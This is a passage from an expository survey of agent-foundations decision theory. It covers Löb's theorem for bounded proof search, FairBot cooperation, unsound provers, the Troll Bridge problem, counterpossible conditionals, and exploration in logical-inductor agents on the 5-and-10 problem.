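Critch allows proofs in PA to use binary numerals and abbreviations. A single general proof can then cover all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. The length of the proof for each k therefore grows roughly like the logarithm of k, as in Slepnev's rough argument about his puzzle program. If f grows faster than that, the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

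"Fast enough" must also account for the length of a second proof. The argument requires PA to prove that a given proof exists, and this second proof may be longer than the original. Critch thought it reasonable to expect its length to grow only in proportion to the original's, but didn't prove this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves instead that the length grows no faster than a fixed power of the original length. This is enough because any fixed power of the logarithm of k is much smaller than k once k is large.

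To apply the bounded theorem to agent one, let the agent search proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be "the agent with limit k takes the $5". If p(k) has a proof of at most k/2 characters, a few more lines turn it into a proof that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0. For large k, the longer proof still fits within the limit, so the agent takes the $5. PA can prove this implication for all large k at once, so by the theorem the agent takes the $5 whenever k is above some threshold.

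The same equation is useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as with Slepnev's cooperating programs. Critch's FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, "both cooperate" is equivalent to "it is provable that both cooperate", which has the form of agent one's equation. The two programs cooperate if the limits on their proof searches are large enough. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, all of them either expected the searches to reach their limits without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

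If agent two has a limit of k characters, PA can prove that the agent takes the $10. As with the exhaustive agent of 2010, no such proof can be much shorter than the limit.

However, the proof needn't record the agent's whole search. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) restates an older theorem that a system such as PA can prove that none of its proofs of length m or less ends in a contradiction, using a proof no longer than a fixed power of m. If agent two took the $5, PA would have a proof of a contradiction, not vastly longer than k characters. So a proof that agent two takes the $10 should need only about a power of k characters, whereas the number of candidate proofs the agent searches grows exponentially with k.

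The level calculation doesn't yet have a complete counterpart for bounded agents. Critch suspected that all the theorems of provability logic might have bounded versions. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran also proved a bounded version of the optimality result. Fallenstein described it as more complicated, and it was still unpublished when the modal version appeared.

The bounded theorem also doesn't give the threshold as a number. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P is, given a proof of "□P implies P" with k characters. He reports that Duclaux and colleagues have used Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs, to check cooperation between proof-based programs. But to calculate the limit at which two FairBots start to cooperate in a specific proof system, one still has to verify a condition on growth rates that Critch's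 theorem needs. Levine suggests starting with a weak system and two fully written-out agents, and tabulating the smallest limit that works.

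## Unsound provers and the fear of them

Most of the guarantees so far assume that PA proves only truths. Few logicians doubt this, but a programmer could choose worse axioms than PA's or write a buggy proof checker. And because PA can't prove its own consistency, an agent that reasons in PA can't rule out a fault even when there is none, which alone can cost the agent money.

### Three kinds of bad prover

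An inconsistent prover proves every statement, including "A()≠a" for every action a. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* raised the case where the chicken-rule agent's system proves that the agent takes neither of its two actions. The agent then returns whichever action it checks first. In Newcomb's problem, it gets $1,000,000 if the programmer happened to list one-boxing first and $1,000 otherwise.

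The exhaustive agent of 2010 does no better if a contradiction has a proof well within its bound N. Its list then pairs each action with every number short enough to fit, so its choice depends on proof lengths and the tie-break rule. But a contradiction does no harm if its shortest proof is long enough. If the highest entry on the list were false, tracing the runs of A and U would refute it, giving a proof of a contradiction not much longer than the trace. If the system has no proof of a contradiction that short, the highest entry is true and the agent receives the utility listed there.

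A consistent prover can still prove falsehoods, but these don't mislead the exhaustive agent. A and U are ordinary programs that halt, so any system that includes PA can prove what they return, and a false action-utility statement would contradict that result. A consistent system can prove other falsehoods, such as "PA is inconsistent", but the agent doesn't act on them. The agent with the oracle is less robust, because PA can't trace its run, and adding "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom can make it take both boxes.

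Finally, a prover may prove only truths but select them badly, as Slepnev's searcher Q does. Both agents avoid this problem as long as they do their own searching. But suppose that in the 5-and-10 problem, a prover gives the agent only the results that the $5 yields 5 and, if it finds a proof, that the $10 yields 0. If the second result is provable, the exhaustive agent has nothing better on its list and takes the $5, which makes the result true. By Löb's theorem, the second result is therefore provable. The chicken rule doesn't help, because this prover never passes on a proof that the agent won't take the $10.

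### Errors about the bill left on the table

A prover with a bug can do the same harm without Löb's theorem. Suppose it correctly reports that taking the $5 yields 5 but wrongly reports that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent takes the $5 and receives 5. The report about the $10 is now vacuously true because the agent did not take it, so anyone who compared the reports with what happened would find no mistake.

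If the prover had wrongly reported that the $5 yields 20, the agent would have taken the $5, received 5 and discovered the error. An agent with one report per action can therefore discover that it overrated the action it took, but not that it underrated an action it rejected.

Such an error is easier to detect if the agent also derives its consequences. Suppose a programmer adds "A()=10 implies U()=0" to PA as an axiom. The natural proof that taking the $10 yields 10 still exists, and together the two statements prove "A()≠10". The chicken-rule agent therefore takes the $10. If N allows the extra lines, the exhaustive agent proves that taking the $10 yields a billion, so it takes the $10 too. An axiom that the $5 yields 20 would likewise make both agents take the $5. So if there is a natural proof of what a bill yields, a false axiom about that bill makes these agents take it, and the payoff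 then shows that the axiom is false.

### Judging a probability function by its truthfulness

One way to try to catch a bad prover is to check how often it is wrong. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had once thought this might work for an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. The agent uses a function to assign a probability to every statement "A()=a implies U()=u", then takes the action with the highest expected utility. To choose a good function, one would penalise each candidate for any probability it gives to false statements.

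The commenter's counterexample was the world that pays 1000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. Suppose the possible utilities are 1, 5 and 1000, and compare two functions:

| | Misleading function | Sensible function |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of action 1 | 1 (99%) or 5 (1%) | 1000 (99%) or 5 (1%) |
| Utility of action 2 | 5 (99%) or 1 (1%) | 5 (99%) or 1 (1%) |
| Expected utility of actions 1 and 2 | 1.04 and 4.96 | 990.05 and 4.96 |
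| Agent takes | action 2 | action 1 |
| Agent receives | 5 | 1000 |
| Probability given to false statements | 1% | 1% |

With the misleading function, the agent takes action 2, so every statement about action 1 is true and carries no penalty. The only false statement this function assigns any probability is that action 2 yields 1. The sensible function also assigns 1% to one false statement, that action 1 yields 5, so the two functions get the same score.

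The commenter added up the probabilities for each action because different utilities exclude each other, but material conditionals that give the same action different utilities can all be true. If the agent doesn't take action 1, it is true that action 1 implies a utility of 1, a utility of 5 and a utility of 1000. A function that tracked only truth would give all three statements a probability near 100%, and the agent couldn't calculate an expected utility from them. If the three probabilities must add up to 100%, the function has to divide them among true statements, and the penalty doesn't favor the useful one.

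The obvious remedy is for the agent to try the other action. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes a minimal rule that an agent's expectation about an action must match what happens if it takes that action. The agent can test such an expectation only by taking the action. An agent with the misleading function would need to try action 1 only once. But Demski warns against forcing an agent to try everything, since it would eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would rather have it experiment when the information seems worth the risk.

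### Troll Bridge

Testing an action also assumes that the payoff doesn't depend on why the agent takes it, which is false in Demski's *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a river by bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is safe but unpleasant, and is worth 0. Crossing the bridge is worth 10, unless the agent's logic is inconsistent, in which case a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

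    U():
      if A() = cross:
        return −10 if PA is inconsistent, otherwise 10
      otherwise return 0

The agent in Eisenstat's original example looked for a proof of only one statement. This one looks for the best utility that it can prove for any action, and it handles the 5-and-10 problem correctly:

    A():
      for u = 10, then u = 0:
        if PA proves "A()=cross implies U()=u", return cross
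        if PA proves "A()=wade implies U()=u", return wade
      return wade

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. But the agent doesn't cross, because PA proves "A()=cross implies U()=−10", which means that crossing yields −10.

1. Suppose that PA proves X, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0. Either of these conflicts with X, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
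3. PA then proves every statement that begins "A()=cross implies", including the one that ends in U()=10. The agent asks about that one first and crosses if the answer is yes. PA can verify all this, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves X, then X is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

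PA proves that wading yields 0 and doesn't prove that crossing yields more, so the agent wades. It misses out on 10 because it can't rule out a fault in PA, even though PA has no such fault.

A proof of X is compatible with PA being consistent, because X is true of an agent that wades. The inconsistency in step 4 follows only if we also suppose that the agent crosses. This answers one reader's objection that if PA is consistent, the agent can't prove that crossing yields −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

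Another commenter found a gap in Demski's own write-up. Demski supposes first that the agent crosses and then that X is provable, and he applies Löb's theorem while the first supposition is still in force, which isn't valid in general. Reversing the order of the suppositions fixes this. Since X already begins with "if the agent crosses", one can suppose that X is provable, derive X, and then apply Löb's theorem with no supposition still in force.

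The same commenter objected that the result depends on the agent's last line. If the agent crosses by default, it might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and step 2 fails. Demski answered that one can change the troll so that it also blows up the bridge if the agent reaches its last line. The agent's reasoning then no longer implies that crossing would make PA inconsistent, but the agent still treats the explosion as certain. Demski said he hadn't checked this variant in detail.

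### Is the refusal reasonable?

Demski accepts the refusal and objects only to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode. Eisenstat had made the same point in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Even someone who thinks both outcomes deserve some probability should be surprised by a method that is certain of the less plausible one.

Demski compares the agent to someone who follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what you would expect if you learned that you had taken it. The standard objection to this theory is the smoking lesion, an imaginary defect that causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. Similarly, crossing the bridge is a sign of inconsistent logic,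 so the agent doesn't cross, even though staying off the bridge doesn't change its logic.

One defence of the agent is that it is right about itself, since anyone who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The commenter who made this point thought the agent's conditionals were correct for an observer but wrong for the agent while it decides. Eisenstat had likewise objected to reasoning backwards from the action to its causes.

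Another commenter defended the agent more fully. An agent that reasons in PA can't judge PA from outside, so as far as it can tell, anything could make PA inconsistent. PA would be inconsistent if the agent saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, or if an agent did what its code rules out. On this view, Demski rejects the agent's reasoning only because he already trusts PA. Demski replied that he didn't find this kind of control absurd in itself. He objected that the agent is sure the bridge will collapse when, in some sense, its only reason is that it is sure, and that reasoning this way leads to worse results.

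That circularity seems to me the best objection, but it is hard to sustain against an agent that acts only on proofs. Demski came close to saying so. After a long exchange about chess, he conceded that it can make sense to expect more bad moves from yourself after a move that looks bad, but not when the move looks bad only because you expect to follow it with bad moves. He could imagine counting the proof-based agent among the sensible cases, because it can't know that crossing is safe, and that is an independent reason not to cross. So he put more weight on the case of an agent that can take a calculated risk.

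### An agent that could weigh the risk

This agent assigns probabilities to statements, giving 1 to those PA proves and 0 to those PA refutes. If crossing has probability 0, the agent crosses at once, and if wading has probability 0, it wades. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

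Suppose again that PA proves X and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of X, so unless crossing has probability 0, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, and would wade. The agent can therefore only have crossed because crossing had probability 0, so the troll blows up the bridge and X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X, and the agent wades.

The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, crossing would be worthwhile for anyone who thought the bridge had more than about a one in ten million chance of holding. The agent still wades because it is certain of the explosion, and its refusal is much harder to defend when the loss is this small.

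Experience doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose the agent faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes chooses at random to learn. Demski counts a random choice as another "dumb reason" for crossing, so the troll blows up the bridge then too. Random exploration works much like the chicken rule, because both make an agent take an action it otherwise wouldn't. The derivation still works with two bad reasons for crossing instead of one. According to Demski, an agent based on logical induction could cross safely for a long time, get 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. He leaves out the proof for this case.

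A simpler learner that doesn't use logic can also fail. If it starts out expecting crossing to go badly, it crosses only at random, and the troll punishes it every time. But Demski doesn't count this as a true Troll Bridge, because a learner that starts out optimistic crosses and keeps crossing. In a true Troll Bridge, the agent won't cross whatever beliefs it starts with, even though it seems that it could cross safely. A troll that demanded a history of safe crossings would stop every learner, but then no agent could make a safe first crossing, so there would be nothing wrong with giving up.

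### Doubts about the probabilistic version

Real agents don't know everything that PA proves, and one commenter argued that this breaks the derivation. If □ means "provable in PA", an agent may cross because it hasn't yet found the proof of X. If □ means "found by the agent's search", it describes a system that proves only finitely many statements, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Demski replied that the argument needs only an agent that accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one, and he pointed to Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. This approach seems plausible, but nobody in the discussion checked that the agent meets the bounded theorem's conditions.

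Paul Christiano, too, wrote in a comment on *policy selection solves most problems* that, "without thinking too carefully", he didn't believe the Troll Bridge argument. He thought it needed great care with Löb's theorem and the phrase "sufficiently large". The agent was based on a logical inductor, which sets probabilities through a market where simple programs bet on statements. Christiano suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial money wants the agent to cross.

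The respondent said this depends on how the market treats proofs. If a proved statement jumps to probability 1, that trader loses all its money as soon as a proof that crossing is bad appears, and the argument works. If the probability only rises quickly, the argument might fail. The respondent agreed that someone should check this more carefully.

*Passing Troll Bridge* makes use of this weak point. In a standard logical inductor, a trader can wait for a proof of a statement and then bet so much on it that the other traders' bets don't matter. The agent then acts on the statement, which supplies the step from "X is provable" to "X is true". If traders' bets are limited, the agent might see a proof of X and still not believe it. The step then fails, Löb's theorem no longer applies, and the agent can cross. Demski finds the approach interesting but "worryingly unprincipled". There are good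 reasons to want an agent to respect logic more tightly, since it then makes fewer losing bets, but here doing so leads to a worse decision.

### Ways across the bridge

One commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking when the subject looks dangerous, or go back to its earlier beliefs if it finds a proof like that of X. Demski answered that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. Going back can also fail. For example, a predictor might punish every action but one, and only if the agent works out this scheme. An agent that works it out and then goes back to its earlier beliefs has triggered the punishment and forgotten how to avoid it.

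Dropping the chicken rule wouldn't easily solve the problem either. Demski notes that all his examples use some version of the rule, but without it the agent would again be open to spurious proofs, which he considers much more common. He allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, and that any agent that reasons logically may have to accept such losses.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski looks for another answer in which the agent still fully trusts proofs. The agent keeps two estimates for each action: what it would conclude on learning that it had taken the action, and what it expects when it chooses. A proof of X would lower the first estimate for crossing but not necessarily the second. So if X were provable, the agent could still expect 10 from crossing and cross for that reason. That isn't a dumb reason, so the bridge would hold. PA can then no longer derive X from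 the supposition that X is provable, so the argument never produces a proof of X, and in practice the two estimates never differ. Demski hadn't yet built an agent that works this way.

A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses despite a proof that crossing is bad. Demski thinks this would remove the puzzle, because it would be plain that nobody should cross. The troll would punish every agent that departs from the proof-based way of judging actions, and agents that follow it never cross. For the same reason, he thinks a "dumb reason" must be one that supporters of the decision theory being tested would themselves call dumb. Some supporters of the proof-based theory don't accept that Troll Bridge meets this standard. They find it perfectly sensible for the agent to think that crossing would make PA inconsistent, and Demski agrees that the case against their theory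 depends almost entirely on whether they are right.

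## Agents that give up the material conditional

Most of the remedies so far change how the agent searches or add a rule to the search. The agent still infers an action's outcome from statements of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blamed this use of "implies", arguing that spurious proofs are a bug in systems that "hack logical-if to substitute for counterfactual-if" so that they can reuse theorem provers. The commenter was impressed by how well the hack works and not surprised that it fails in some cases.

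The commenter also thought that almost any other system would avoid the bug, so avoiding it is only weak evidence in favor of a new formalism. The post's author replied that the problem isn't limited to theorem provers. If an agent judges actions by conditional probability and is certain that it will take the $5, its expected value for taking the $10 is undefined. The commenter conceded that the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still thought it was hard only within certain systems.

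### Suppositions that contradict mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein diagnosed the problem more carefully in a 2015 paper. It is logically impossible for a deterministic agent to take an action other than the one it actually takes, and philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible. Since everything follows from a falsehood, formal logic gives no reason to prefer one counterpossible to another.

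People seem able to tell good counterfactuals from bad ones even when the premise is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems right that the internet's cryptography would fail if P equalled NP, and it would still seem right if someone proved that P doesn't equal NP.

Replacing "implies" with the "would" of standard philosophical theories doesn't help, because those theories treat every counterpossible as true. "If A returned 10, U would return 0" is then as empty as the material version. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, challenges this orthodoxy with two examples from the theory of computation:

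- If an algorithm could decide which logical formulas are valid, an algorithm could also decide which programs halt. (True.)
- If an algorithm could decide which logical formulas are valid, an algorithm could also decide which statements of arithmetic are true. (False.)

No algorithm can do any of these things, so both conditionals suppose something impossible. They differ because one can convert a method for the first problem into a method for halting, but deciding arithmetical truth is much harder. Computability theory has an exact account of when solving one problem would help to solve another. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no comparable account of what else would change if a program returned a different value, and they weren't sure that the question had a meaningful answer.

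*On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) gives rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions. The rules treat an assumption differently depending on its factual status. An agent would have an additional difficulty using such rules, because it doesn't know which of its suppositions are contrary to fact until it chooses.

Replacing the material conditional with a better one might not solve every problem, either. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human remembers that UDT is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent simulates the human, sees the 9 and writes 1. It wins less than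 a weaker reasoner, although it has made no obvious mistake about what its other options would bring.

### Trying each action as a constant

The most direct replacement uses no conditional. The programmer makes the actor an input to the world program, and the agent works out what U returns when the agent is replaced by a program that simply takes action a. A LessWrong writer proposed this in 2021 for the agent in *Embedded Agency*, and later restated the problem in *a rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal*.

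An earlier proposal in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* is nearly the same. The agent numbers its decisions. For each action, it considers a copy of itself that takes that action immediately when it reaches the decision with the current number, and otherwise runs as before.

For the 5-and-10 problem, with "constant 5" and "constant 10" as the two copies, the programs are roughly these:

    U(actor):
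      if actor() = 5, return 5
      if actor() = 10, return 10

    A():
      for a long but limited time, look for a proof of
        "U(constant 5)=x, and U(constant 10)=y", where x is greater than y
      if the search finds one, return 5
      otherwise return 10

This agent has the same default as the one in *Embedded Agency*, but it takes the $10. The old derivation worked because taking the $5 makes "A()=10 implies U()=0" vacuously true. "U(constant 10)=0" is not a conditional, so nothing the agent does can make it true. PA proves in a few lines that U(constant 10) is 10, and if PA is consistent, it proves no other value. The search order therefore doesn't matter, and the writer expected any reasonable kind of proof search to work.

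The method also works for several choices in a row. Suppose the agent chooses 5 or 10 twice, and receives the amount only if the two choices match. A copy with a fixed first choice still runs the original program for its second choice. That program can read the copy's code, so it determines the first choice and matches it. The copy therefore receives 10 if its first choice is fixed at 10, and 5 if it is fixed at 5.

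### The predictor's copy of the agent

In Newcomb's problem, everything depends on which program the predictor examines. If U passes the constant program to the predictor as well, one box brings $1,000,000 and two bring $1,000, and the agent takes one. But a predictor that acted earlier would have examined the agent's actual program:

    U(actor):
      box1 = 1000
      box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
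      return box2 + (box1 if actor() = 2, otherwise 0)

Substitution now fails as it did in Nesov's variant with the second program A2. U(constant 2) is always 1,000 more than U(constant 1), so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

Löb's theorem can produce a self-fulfilling proof even here. Suppose the agent A takes both boxes if it proves "U(constant 2)=1000, and U(constant 1)=0", and otherwise takes one. If that statement has a proof, A returns 2, the opaque box is empty, and both figures are correct. Ignoring limits on proof length, PA can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves the statement, and the agent takes both boxes. Neither half of the statement is vacuous, since a one-boxing program really would get nothing if the predictor had examined A rather than the program itself.

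One reader of the 2021 proposal agreed that it handled the choice between $5 and $10 but called it basically causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes and holds everything else fixed. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the consequence with two identical agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p+1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting for every p, even though the two agents can't act differently.

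The proposer replied that the aim was a formalism in which an agent that proves things about itself can get the 5-and-10 problem right, perhaps the easiest decision imaginable, and had never been to solve hard decision problems. The proposer thought other decision theories could be built on the same foundation, and had in mind an extension that would express UDT or something very close to it.

This is a fair reply to the charge, but it gives up what made the proofs attractive. The writer had already noticed one drawback. Some programs cooperate only if doing so makes their opponent cooperate. A copy of the agent with its action fixed would act the same way whatever the program did, so the program defects against it. The agent therefore expects the program to defect against either action, and it defects too.

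The obvious repair is to change every copy of the agent at once. Soares and Fallenstein consider a diagram in which a single node represents the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to each place where that output matters. To evaluate an action, one sets the node to that action and follows the arrows. For two identical agents, this correctly assigns 2 to cooperating and 1 to defecting.

But someone has to draw the diagram. To draw it, the agent would need to recognise its own algorithm even when it is written in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also need to handle an opponent that copies its action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and algorithms that never refer to the agent but are still correlated with it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* notes that functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, has a similar gap, since fully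 specifying it still requires "a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals".

Proof search doesn't need this diagram, because proving things about U identifies the relevant copies along the way. A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* said that its remedy reintroduces a "cartesian barrier" that separates the decision process from everything else. *Threatening to do the impossible*, the 2023 post that reinvented the chicken rule, keeps the material conditional for this reason. Its agent supposes that it takes the action in the world it is already in, so anything provable about similar agents still applies.

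### A small chance of acting at random

Conditional probability is another way to interpret "if". The probability of getting 10 if the agent takes the $10 is then the probability that it takes the $10 and gets 10, divided by the probability that it takes the $10. If the agent is certain not to take it, this is 0 divided by 0.

*Threatening to do the impossible* describes a small chance of random action as the usual way around this problem. In the 2011 discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a commenter proposed using this chance only as an aid in proofs, so the agent wouldn't have to act randomly. The proofs would assume that every program in the problem has an independent probability p of being replaced by one that chooses at random.

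In Newcomb's problem, suppose that the agent has somehow proved that it takes both boxes. It now considers the misleading claim that taking one box brings nothing:

1. The agent takes one box only if a random program replaces it and happens to choose one box. This has probability p/2.
2. One box brings nothing only if the predictor also goes wrong and expects two boxes, which has probability p/2 again. Both things happen with probability p²/4.
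3. Dividing the second figure by the first gives p/2 as the probability that one box brings nothing, if the agent takes one box.
4. Otherwise the opaque box is full, so one box brings $1,000,000 with probability 1−p/2.

As p shrinks, the misleading estimate goes to 0 and the correct one goes to 1. The agent would therefore take one box, so it couldn't have had a valid proof that it takes both.

Slepnev pointed out that U calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. The calculation assumes that a working predictor foresees what the replacement program does, so the same replacement must affect both calls. He agreed that the method solves Newcomb's problem on this assumption, but thought the assumption was too strong. He suspected that the method fails if the two calls go wrong independently.

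A short calculation supports him. When only the choosing call goes wrong, the predictor still runs the normal agent, expects two boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The two probabilities then change places, and one box brings nothing with probability 1−p/2. These are the expected payoffs if p is 1% and the agent normally takes both boxes:

| How the two calls to A go wrong | One box | Both boxes |
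|---|---|---|
| Together | $995,000 | $6,000 |
| Independently | $5,000 | $6,000 |

The commenter replied that nobody has to implement the imagined randomness, so one can define it any way that works. But to make the copies go wrong together, one must first identify them. The commenter admitted that this resembled Slepnev's usual objection, that one can't separate A from the rest of the universe, but hoped to make precise which parts of a world count as agents. Slepnev wanted a "crisp" definition of optimisation that didn't rely on the agent's fuzzy judgement about which parts those are.

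Conditioning on an action can also mislead an agent when the action has nonzero probability, as with Demski and Garrabrant's agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Soares and Fallenstein give an example without any damage. An agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the agent perfectly, sends it a request for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. Once the agent receives the request, it expects to lose $100 million conditional on paying and $150 million conditional on refusing. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Such an agent loses about $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that always refuses.

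### A bet on the bill the agent never takes

Slepnev explained the move from proofs to probabilities in the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*. He said modal UDT was as far as the proof-based approach went, because the world looks more like a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by simple local rules) than a modal formula. An agent in such a world often can't prove what its actions will lead to, but it might still generalise from experience using a logical inductor, which contains a market of betting programs.

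*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* tests this idea on a long series of 5-and-10 problems. In each round the agent uses the market to estimate the expected utility of each bill, conditional on taking it, and takes the bill with the higher estimate. With some logical inductors, the agent keeps taking the $5 forever instead of learning to take the $10.

Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader bets that the agent gets 5 if it takes the $5, and 0 if it takes the $10. It makes these bets with conditional contracts, which are void if the condition is false. For the bet about the $10, the trader can build the contract by buying shares that pay out if the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing, and covering the cost by selling shares that pay out if the agent takes the $10.

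The agent sees these prices and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 were right, and none of the shares about the $10 pays anything. The trader has lost no money, so it can make the same bets in the next round. The other traders don't have enough money to move the prices much, even if their predictions are more accurate.

This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem or a proof that the agent won't take the $10. The agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take, and the post describes the spurious proofs of earlier agents as another form of this problem.

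One reader asked whether such a wealthy trader was representative. Someone replied that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. They expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called that a difficult question. The reader also suggested adding other traders who bet that each action has at least some small probability. This wouldn't cost the first trader anything, because its contracts remain void unless the agent takes the $10.

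Another reader noted that agents with a provability oracle don't need the chicken rule, so the approximation might be at fault. According to the reply, an inductor does solve this particular problem if it gives probability 1 to every provable statement and follows the basic rules of logic. But the example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent can't find a proof of what each action leads to.

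### Forced exploration and its costs

The post's first remedy is to make the agent explore by taking an action with a small probability ε, whatever the market predicts. Because the agent is a deterministic program, it uses pseudorandom numbers to do this. It then sometimes takes the $10 and gets 10, and the rich trader's contracts lose money. In the long run, the agent takes the $5 in at most about a fraction ε of rounds.

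The obvious problem, which Demski warned about, is that the agent will sooner or later try something disastrous. According to the post, a second problem is more serious. The agent can now take an action either because it expects the most from that action or because the exploration rule requires it, and other agents may predict these two cases differently. Suppose the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability that a predictor assigns to its taking the $5. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, so it can't predict when the agent will explore.

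If the agent nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $105 each time. When it explores the $10, the predictor still expects the $5, and the agent gets about $110. It learns that the $10 is worth more and starts taking it regularly. The predictor then learns to expect the $10, and the agent ends up with little more than $10. Exploring the $5 doesn't lead the agent back to taking it regularly, because the predictor expects the $10 whether or not the agent explores.

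An exploring agent also learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. Its random defections improve its results at first because the opponent doesn't foresee them. By the time the opponent expects defection, the agent treats that expectation as unrelated to its own choice. Both failures resemble the second row of the table for Newcomb's problem, where the agent's random choice and the prediction are unrelated.

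This difficulty would disappear if the predictor could foresee the exploration, because exploring the $5 would then bring the large reward and exploring the $10 would forfeit it. But the post describes another problem that this wouldn't solve. The agent knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor predicts that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $10 on a 1 and the $5 on a 0.

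The agent learns to take the $10 in both cases. When the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, and when it is 1, the agent can no longer control what it would have done on a 0. The post compares this to poker, and to routinely being discreet so that your silence doesn't reveal when you have a secret. An updateless agent would choose its whole policy from its prior, before seeing the bit. The post's author didn't know how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't include a prior that the agent could return to.
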